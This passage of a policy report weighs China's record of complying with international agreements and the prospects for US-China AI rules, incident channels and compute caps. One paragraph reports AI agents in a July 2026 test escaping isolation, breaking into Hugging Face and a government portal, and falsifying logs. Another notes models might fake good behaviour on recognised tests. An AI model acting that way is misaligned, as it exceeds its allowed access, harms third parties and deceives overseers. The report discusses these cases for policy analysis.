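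*Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, by the American environmental group NRDC, points out that emissions began to fall shortly after scientists publicised the problem. Chinese authorities had by then identified and closed some illegal factories. Exposure probably helped prompt China to act. But emissions of two related chemicals, which factories release when they make CFC-11, started falling one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself. Production therefore seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, perhaps beginning before scientists publicised the problem. Central pollution inspectors already working in the provinces may have contributed to the decline.

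No evidence has emerged that Beijing ordered or approved the production. The most likely culprits are small companies that wanted a cheaper ingredient, helped by officials who did not look closely. The parties to the protocol never formally found China in breach. Instead, they agreed to extend atmospheric monitoring to regions that existing stations could not observe. By then, companies had produced the gas for about five years, and up to 112,000 tonnes more of it may remain in eastern China, mostly in foam that will leak for decades.

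### Trade rulings and purchase targets

China accepted a court-like procedure for settling trade disputes when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. A panel rules on each complaint, and if the losing state does not comply, the winner may eventually raise tariffs on it. The loser owes nothing for damage it did before its deadline to comply.

China has lost many cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and has usually changed the rule at issue. One of the costlier changes concerned rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China produced over 90 percent of the world's supply and limited exports with quotas and duties. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in March 2012 and won in 2014. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015 and the duties that May. But in April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began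 to require export licences for several rare earths, this time citing national security. WTO rules have an exception for security, so a new complaint would have been harder to win.

In other cases China has obeyed the letter of a ruling while protecting its own companies. A WTO panel found in 2012 that China discriminated against foreign payment-card companies. China accepted the ruling and promised to open the market, but it took years to issue the necessary regulations. The first foreign company to get a licence was American Express, in 2020. By then, Chinese consumers were paying by phone through Alipay and WeChat. Timothy Webster, an American law professor who reviewed China's early WTO cases in 2014, called this pattern "paper compliance".

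A tribunal also needs a measure it can identify. China has sometimes punished trading partners without publishing any rule, as when its ports stopped clearing Australian coal in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. An unwritten instruction to customs officers is hard to prove, and China can deny that it exists.

The Phase One agreement of January 2020 with the United States set numerical targets but had no tribunal. China undertook to buy 200 billion dollars more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research institute, compared the commitment with trade statistics from both countries. He found that China had bought 58 percent of the promised total, less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Purchases of farm products reached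 83 percent of their target.

The pandemic reduced trade, and Boeing could not deliver its best-selling aircraft for much of the period. The targets were also unrealistic from the start, since they depended on what thousands of companies chose to buy. China did better on commitments that its regulators could carry out, such as opening financial services to foreign ownership. The United States kept its existing tariffs but imposed no new penalty for the shortfall when the two years ended. The case shows that measuring compliance exactly achieves little if nobody has decided the penalty for a shortfall.

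### The pledge on commercial hacking

China's promise on cyber theft may be the commitment it has made to the United States that is most similar to a two-country agreement on AI. In September 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary espionage. It was a political statement with no inspectors, so American intelligence agencies and private security companies checked for compliance.

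One of these companies, FireEye, examined break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. In June 2016 it reported that their successful attacks had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline had started in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi also began to reorganise the armed forces during this period, and shortly before the 2015 summit Washington prepared sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from theft. The pledge probably confirmed a change that these pressures had already begun.

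FireEye could count only the attacks it detected, so a shift to fewer, more skilful hackers would have produced a similar decline. Some of the hacking did move from military units to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to catch.

The improvement did not last. By late 2018, with the two countries in a trade war, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge. That December the United States charged two men with working with the ministry to steal data from companies in at least a dozen countries. Britain and other allies supported the accusation, and China denied it, as it had earlier ones. The United States responded mainly by indicting people it could not arrest. The pledge had produced perhaps two or three years of better behaviour, for as long as Beijing wanted good relations and believed sanctions were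 likely.

### The South China Sea award

China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters close to the Philippines. Both countries belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China helped negotiate in the 1970s and ratified in 1996. The convention gives a coastal state rights over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes. The Philippines brought a case against China under the convention in 2013.

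In July 2016 the tribunal ruled unanimously that China's claim to historic rights across the area had no legal basis where it exceeded the convention's limits. It also found that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China had refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and maritime boundaries, which China had formally excluded from arbitration in 2006. The tribunal rejected most of these objections. China declared the award null and void.

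The award had some indirect effect. A few months later, after a new Philippine president had set the ruling aside and sought better relations, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, a reef it had controlled since 2012. China treated this as a favour it could withdraw, and later restricted access again. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese coast guard ships repeatedly used water cannon against Philippine vessels, in full view of journalists and satellites. Detection made little difference, since the tribunal had no means of enforcing the award and no other state was willing to fight for it. The United States, another great power, also ignored a court on a security matter when it lost a case to Nicaragua in 1986.

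### Where outsiders could not check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspectors. The US State Department believes that China had a biological weapons programme before and after joining, and has never shown that it dismantled the programme. The department is also concerned about more recent research at Chinese military medical institutes. China says it has never developed biological weapons, and it submits the annual reports on laboratories and research that members have agreed to exchange. The US evidence is largely secret and China writes its own reports, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States itself rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect company secrets.

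A similar dispute over COVID-19 became public. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and keep sharing detailed information afterward. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January 2020, but the authorities did not release it. A team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the sequence on 11 January without official permission, and officials closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

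A WHO mission reached Wuhan a year later. One of its members, the Australian doctor Dominic Dwyer, said that China had refused to hand over the raw data on 174 early patients and provided only a summary. In July 2021 China rejected a plan for further work that included laboratory audits. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that it still lacked genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets and information about safety at the city's laboratories. China maintains that it has shared everything relevant. WHO can ask for data but can't enter a country without consent, and the regulations are vague about how far a government must cooperate with an inquiry into a disease's origins years later. China could therefore withhold the evidence without clearly breaking a rule. Its conduct shows that it will accept years of suspicion rather than let outsiders investigate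 a politically dangerous question, though the missing data don't reveal how the pandemic began.

China's nuclear arms talks with the United States produced no obligations. The two governments met in November 2023 for their first such talks in nearly five years, and in July 2024 China suspended them in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension broke no agreement, and China has long argued that the United States and Russia should reduce their far larger arsenals first. Disputes over other issues could also disrupt an AI agreement if its inspections or technical meetings depended on the general state of relations.

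### China as an enforcer

China has also had to enforce sanctions against another country, North Korea. Because China accounts for most of North Korea's foreign trade, the sanctions work only as well as China enforces them. From North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006 to December 2017, China voted for every Security Council resolution that imposed or tightened them, though it usually negotiated weaker terms first. In September 2017, for example, the United States wanted to cut off North Korea's oil supply, but the Council agreed to limit it instead.

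For ten years the sanctions on North Korea had a modest effect, because China left large exceptions for ordinary trade. Resolutions in 2017 then banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by more than 90 percent, from about 2.6 billion dollars in 2016 to about 0.2 billion in 2018. These figures come from China's own customs office and exclude smuggling, but reports from the border about closed factories and idle traders supported them.

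Enforcing the sanctions did real harm to North Korea, a neighbour whose collapse China fears. China enforced them partly because two pressures had made that safer than ignoring them. First, North Korea had tested missiles that could reach the United States, and President Trump was threatening war on China's border. Second, the US Treasury had begun to penalise Chinese companies that traded with North Korea, and in 2017 it moved to cut a Chinese bank, the Bank of Dandong, off from the American financial system.

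Once Trump and Kim Jong Un started meeting in 2018, the danger of war receded and enforcement of the sanctions on North Korea loosened. A UN panel of experts, which included a Chinese member, tracked violations with satellite images and shipping records. It published an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, largely by transferring it between ships and on to Chinese waters. North Korean labourers also remained in China after the UN's December 2019 deadline for sending them home. China usually answered that it enforced the sanctions strictly and that the evidence was insufficient.

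In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over a series of missile launches, while the other 13 members of the UN Security Council voted in favour. China argued that more sanctions would worsen the humanitarian situation and make talks harder. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance, and China abstained. The sanctions remain legally in force, but the UN no longer has anyone whose job is to document who breaks them.

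### Which explanation fits best

| Case | Who could check | Security or political stakes | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at selected nuclear sites | IAEA inspectors | Low, as China lists the sites | Complied |
| Civilian plutonium reports | Nobody independent | High | Stopped after the 2016 figure |
| Chemical plants | OPCW inspectors | Low | Complied |
| CFC-11 ban | Foreign monitoring stations | Low | Companies broke it, then emissions fell |
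| WTO rulings | Tribunal | Mostly low | Usually complied, sometimes late or only in form |
| Phase One purchases | Trade statistics | Low | Reached 58 percent of the target |
| Pledge on commercial hacking | Security companies and US agencies | Medium | Improved, then relapsed |
| South China Sea award | Tribunal, ships and satellites | High | Rejected it |
| Data on COVID-19's origins | WHO, with China's consent | High | Withheld important data |
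| Sanctions on North Korea | UN panel until 2024 | High | Strict in 2017 and 2018, looser later |

China may find it easier to sign a rule it helped to write, but there is no sign that it is more likely to comply with one. It negotiated the hacking pledge and the Phase One targets directly with Washington, and kept neither for long. It helped to write the law of the sea but rejected the arbitral award made under it. Its record at the WTO is fairly good, though most of the WTO's rules existed before it joined.

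Economic cost seems to affect how quickly and fully China complies more than whether it complies at all. China gave up its rare-earth quotas despite their value, and it cut trade with North Korea even though this hurt its own border provinces. It delayed complying on payment cards, where the sums were large but hardly vital.

Good detection has helped most when the violators were companies or when Beijing had something to lose from exposure. The monitoring stations made the CFC-11 emissions impossible to deny, and American indictments gave China more to lose from hacking. But China continued its activities in the South China Sea even though everyone could see them.

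The stakes explain China's record best. China has tended to comply when little was at stake and to break rules when much was, with two exceptions. It fell far short of its purchase commitments under the Phase One trade deal, which involved no great security interest, though a government can't easily create private demand. It also enforced the sanctions on North Korea in 2017 because doing so served its own security, then relaxed them when the threat of war and American penalties receded. High stakes can therefore lead China to comply when breaking a rule looks more dangerous than following it.

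This conclusion needs some caution because it rests on only ten cases, and it is easy to call the stakes high after seeing China refuse. The stakes are also hard to separate from how easily violations can be detected, because governments tend to keep inspectors away from whatever matters most to them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. High compliance with undemanding rules is therefore a poor guide to whether a state would comply with a demanding one. The cases in which China clearly gave something up, such as rare earths and North Korean coal, deserve more weight than its many treaty memberships.

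### How far ozone and trade carry over to AI

In the ozone case, illegal production largely stopped once Beijing wanted it to, even in provinces with a history of hiding pollution. This is somewhat encouraging for AI rules. If a Chinese company broke a training cap against the government's wishes, foreign evidence could help the government catch it.

The comparison between CFC-11 and AI is otherwise weak. CFC-11 drifts to monitoring stations in other countries, while a training run emits nothing so distinctive. Foam makers had legal substitutes at a modest extra cost, but a developer that stops at a compute threshold may have no other way to reach the same capability. The Montreal Protocol also backs its limits with restrictions on trade in the banned chemicals. Most importantly, China's leaders had no strategic use for CFC-11, but they might well want a more capable AI model, in which case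 the government itself would be suspected of breaking the rules.

Trade rulings are also slow. China kept its rare-earth quotas for almost three years after the complaint, several times as long as the American lead in AI, and paid nothing for the delay. A state that exceeded a training cap and complied three years later would have had ample time to build and use the forbidden model, and nobody could take away what it had learned. Retaliatory tariffs also make sense only if money can offset the injury, which is a reasonable assumption about payment cards but a poor one about a military advantage.

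The closer precedents are therefore nuclear safeguards, the hacking pledge and the sanctions on North Korea. In each, China accepted some restraint on a matter close to its security, but either kept control over what inspectors could see or relaxed its restraint when outside pressure declined. On paper, China accepted more under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including challenge inspections that it could not refuse. But China says it had already given up chemical weapons when it agreed to them, and it has no intention of giving up AI.

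## What the United States and other states would accept

If the United States demanded inspections in China, China could demand the same inspections in the United States. Washington's record suggests that it would resist many of these, especially at sites connected with national security. It would more readily accept a narrow agreement with Beijing that kept those sites closed to inspectors and let the president withdraw. Presidents Trump and Xi have taken small steps towards such an agreement since September 2026, though the only public evidence for one of those steps is a television interview.

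### What Washington says

In November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. His administration had taken this line since at least September 2025, when his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The United States would therefore refuse a world regulator, and probably any body in which other members could outvote it, as they could outvote China in WAICO.

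Trump is more open to an agreement with China alone, though he has wavered. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails". He did not explain what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

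At the same press conference Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad and wanted to sell China only older chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), infers that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems a fair reading, and such a position would make a cap on training runs hard to negotiate, because the two countries would disagree over whether the limit should preserve the American lead.

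Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress has passed no such law.

### Treaties and the Senate

A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate if every senator votes, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. It rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on American law, won 61 votes, five short of the two-thirds it needed. An AI treaty with China would need strong support in both parties, and being tough on China is one of the few things they agree on.

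Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. A president can also make some agreements alone, but a 1961 law forbids limiting the country's armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue over whether that law covers a cap on civilian training runs. The law would be much harder to avoid if the cap also applied to the Defense Department.

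The easiest route is a political commitment, which creates no legal duty and needs no vote. President Obama chose it for the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. That March, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in 2018, although Iran was still complying.

Senate approval does not legally prevent a president from leaving a treaty. President George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. But a treaty that has won 67 Senate votes starts with supporters in both parties, which makes leaving it politically harder. Everything Trump and Xi have agreed on AI so far is a political commitment, which either of them, or Trump's successor, could drop in a day.

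### Inspections and rulings

The United States has accepted very intrusive inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors kept a continuous watch outside a private company's rocket plant in Magna, Utah, until 2001. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. Both governments wanted the treaty, and it gave them equal access.

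The United States was more guarded about chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but the Senate attached conditions to its approval, and Congress added more in a 1998 law. The president may refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security, though using this power to block a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach of the convention. No sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. If a company does not consent to an inspection, the government needs a warrant.

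Similar conditions would badly weaken an AI agreement. A US president could refuse inspectors access to the data centre that China suspected. A ban on exporting samples could become a ban on taking training records out of the country, so Chinese experts would have to analyse them in the United States with equipment approved by the US government. China could copy each condition and cite the American law as its model.

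The United States refused inspection altogether for biological weapons. After more than six years of negotiation, members of the Biological Weapons Convention had a draft protocol requiring declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put company secrets and defensive research at risk. In September the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ-production plant in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could do it, and had planned or carried out other projects close to the line between defence and offence. The government called this work defensive, and it may well have been, but inspectors would have found it hard to tell. AI inspectors would have the same trouble, because a training run for cyber defence looks much like one for attack.

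At the UN in September 2025, Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not describe how the system would work. The promise suggests that he does not object in principle to verification, at least of other countries' laboratories.

The United States has also become less willing to accept trade rulings. Since 2017 it has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum at the end of 2019. In December 2022 a WTO panel ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China and three other members. The Biden administration replied that WTO panels should not judge matters of American security. It then appealed, although the appeals body could no longer hear cases.

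The United States did, however, finish destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, under international supervision. It had missed a final deadline in 2012 but continued the work, even though it was expensive and no one could have forced it to. Like China, the United States has complied best where its security did not depend on the forbidden activity. American courts, journalists and legislators make its violations easier to expose, though its elections make its commitments less durable.

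### Controlling American companies

In 2023 President Biden used a law written for wartime production to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president can therefore create or abolish a reporting threshold quickly.

Trump has relied on a voluntary accord that he and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for making sure that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent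 committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance by the same date.

These arrangements could produce records useful to a future inspector. But they make each company answerable to its own board and auditor, and a company that missed a deadline would break no law. To keep a promise to China about training runs, Washington would need a statute or an order with penalties, and would have to defend it in court against some of the richest companies in the world.

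### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The present talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry afterwards confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US trade representative said that export controls on chips were not up for discussion, although China had long wanted to reopen the issue. China's commerce ministry described the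 meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published matching lists of results. In the American version, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. They also agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses the term "AI". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Chinese statements still use "AI".

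The two governments' other statements differ more. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to combine their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", presumably a reference to export controls. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, a commitment that is not on the American list.

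According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted three days later that he had not said whether the incident channel was working yet.

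The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version is broader and would cover a drone choosing its target or a missile-defence system firing within seconds. The second might cover only the order to begin a war, which no government is known to want to leave to a machine.

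China has not publicly confirmed either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. Yet on the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a written declaration on nuclear risks. The leaders were able to put a sensitive military subject in writing but did not do so for AI, perhaps because they had not settled the wording or because one side did not regard the conversation as an agreement.

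| | Incident channel, September | Military decisions, November |
|---|---|---|
| American account | Written list of results | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese account | Written list, nearly the same words | Human control of AI in general |
| Threshold | "Incidents", undefined | "Any" decision or a "major" operation |
| Staffing | Not announced | Not announced |
| Duties | To set up the channel, with no stated duty to use it | To involve a human, with no stated role |
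| Consequences of a breach | None stated | None stated |

The military understanding may change little even if both sides honour it. The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an opponent. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans. An officer who approves every target within two seconds is only formally involved in the decision. Outsiders could not see this, since it depends on software and habits inside a command post. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

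The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026, "Trump says Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami"). In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced an AI text for the summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

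### How an incident channel would work

The company whose system caused an incident would first have to learn of it, and would then report it to its government. Officials there would decide whether it was serious enough to pass on. If so, they would alert a named office in the other country, which could ask questions, warn possible victims and advise its leaders how to react. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need technical staff to run the channel, and would need a domestic reporting system before the two could agree on a threshold.

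China is closer to having such a system. Since November 2025, its rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within a few hours. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report certain serious incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, which is far too slow for a hotline.

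An intrusion in July 2026 is an example of what the channel might carry. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal.

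By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to computers in the United States and asked Washington about it. For a week, American officials could truthfully have answered that they knew of no such operation, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe them. A channel that only passed on companies' reports would have carried nothing until 20 July. The channel would need to carry questions as well as alerts, and the American office would need the authority to make every large developer check its systems immediately.

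Experts also disagree about whether such a case should qualify. Triolo considers an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country a likely trigger, and the July attack would clearly have met that test. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, Beijing might never have heard about the July attack. A low threshold gives early warning but could overwhelm staff with minor reports and expose weaknesses in companies' security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear in September which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

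Nobody has announced who would answer the messages either. The dialogue has run through the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators, who can settle tariffs but do not investigate hacking. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department instead led the American side of the AI talks under Biden, while China's internet regulator and its industry and science ministries had supporting roles. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, the message should reach both leaders quickly. That would require a link to the military crisis channels that the two armed forces are still negotiating.

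The channel would not verify anything. Each government would decide what to report, and the other would have no right to see the logs or question the company. A year without alerts could mean that nothing had happened, or that a company or a government had not reported an incident. A state could also send a false alert, reporting its deliberate attack on a rival's network as an accident by a runaway agent. The rival would need its own evidence to detect the lie.

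The channel would not enforce anything either, because the two governments have not agreed to prevent incidents, compensate victims or punish a failure to report. After Chernobyl, states adopted the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which both countries have joined. It requires them to notify others at once of any accident whose radiation might significantly affect another country, and it lists the information they must give. Even a treaty like that would leave officials on each side to decide whether to use the channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and China faced no consequences for declining.

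The channel could still keep Beijing or Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack. To build it, the two governments would also have to define what counts as an incident and require their companies to report incidents. A treaty on training runs would need similar domestic rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their current relationship.

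### States that could block an agreement or shelter a violator

Two countries could agree on a cap, but other states make the chips, host some of the data centres and vote at the United Nations. The more one of these states could withhold or hide, the more its consent generally matters.

The countries that make chips and chipmaking tools have the most to withhold. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory, and Japan makes essential materials and equipment. These companies' records could show who owns the chips. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their export controls on chipmaking tools in 2023 after American requests, so they would probably help to penalise China. They are unlikely to cut off American companies, because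 both countries depend on the United States for their defence. China will notice this imbalance in any agreement that relies on withholding supplies.

Taiwan also presents a legal problem, because China claims the island and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency has inspected its nuclear reactors for decades through arrangements that involve the United States. A chip register could use a similar arrangement or deal with TSMC directly.

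The European Union already has a compute threshold in law. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer must test it, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, or face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The largest Chinese training run that Epoch AI lists for 2025 exceeded this threshold, as did Grok 4's. The EU could therefore contribute some market pressure to an agreement, along with officials who already work on such rules. It can't order inspections in the United States or China, and the Act does not apply to military systems. France, an EU member, has a veto in the Security Council.

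Russia's main influence over enforcement is its UN veto, which can stop sanctions or end a panel of inspectors, as it did for North Korea in 2024. It also has strong reasons to want a say in any settlement between Washington and Beijing. Russia has few advanced chips and would struggle to host a very large training run, so leaving it out of a cap would carry little risk at present. That risk would grow if chips became easier to buy or if China moved hardware there.

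India would object on principle. It has never joined the NPT, which it regards as dividing the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. It would see a cap that left the strongest models in American and Chinese hands in a similar way. India has joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply alliance, and is attracting very large data centres. It would be more useful inside the agreement than outside it, and would probably ask for access to models or chips in return for joining.

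The Gulf states could shelter a violator soonest, since they have money, energy and growing stocks of chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia. One GB300 does roughly the work of 2.5 H100s. Running at 40 percent of top speed, either company's allotment could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five and a half months. A cap that applied only to American and Chinese territory could therefore be evaded, and a workable one would have to cover the companies and their chips abroad. Washington has strong influence in the Gulf as long as it licenses the chips. If Trump carried out his threat to stop American companies from building data centres overseas, there would be less capacity for hiding a run, but Gulf governments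 could also turn to Chinese suppliers.

### How states have voted at the United Nations

UN votes on AI are not binding, but they show how isolated a government is willing to be. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 152 to four, with 11 abstentions, to request a report on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. By late 2025, under Trump, the United States was voting with Russia against a later resolution on the same subject.

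The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI by consensus, after long negotiations over their terms. China had backed both in its Action Plan. The panel may not recommend policies in its annual summary of the evidence, and no country may have more than two members on it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of the experts were American, the same number as from China.

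The American vote did Washington little harm and did not stop the panel's work. The panel could still be of some use to supporters of a cap. If it found that nobody can show that models above a certain size are under human control, Beijing would have trouble dismissing the finding, because China voted to appoint the scientists. Beijing could more easily dismiss the same claim from an American laboratory.

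## Writing a rule that can be checked, and detecting violations

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would have to decide exactly what to limit. An inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter, but can't tell by looking at a chip what its owner is doing with it. The choice of rule therefore strongly affects whether anyone could detect a violation.

### Four kinds of rule

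A rule can ban a particular use of AI. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November is one example, and a promise never to attack power grids with AI would be another. Outsiders usually see only the result of such a use. After an attack on a grid, investigators might trace the hackers to a country without learning whether an AI model had helped them. They would learn little from the hardware, because running a model takes far less of it than training one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running it afterwards takes only a few.

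A duty to test might require a developer to measure, before releasing a model, how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a foreign government could trust the result only if it knew that the developer had tested the model it actually uses, that neither side could steal secrets during the test, and that the test measured the danger properly. Engineers have made some progress on secrecy. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot in which special hardware let it test a model from the American developer Anthropic confidentially. But testing methods are still immature, and an honest test may still miss the danger. A government also can't rely on just testing the products that foreign companies sell. Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss every model kept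 in-house, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the test questions and fake good behaviour.

A compute threshold is easier to check, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Governments can also apply a threshold before training starts, when nobody can yet predict what the model will be able to do. Earlier agreements have also set numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, partly to hinder work on larger warheads.

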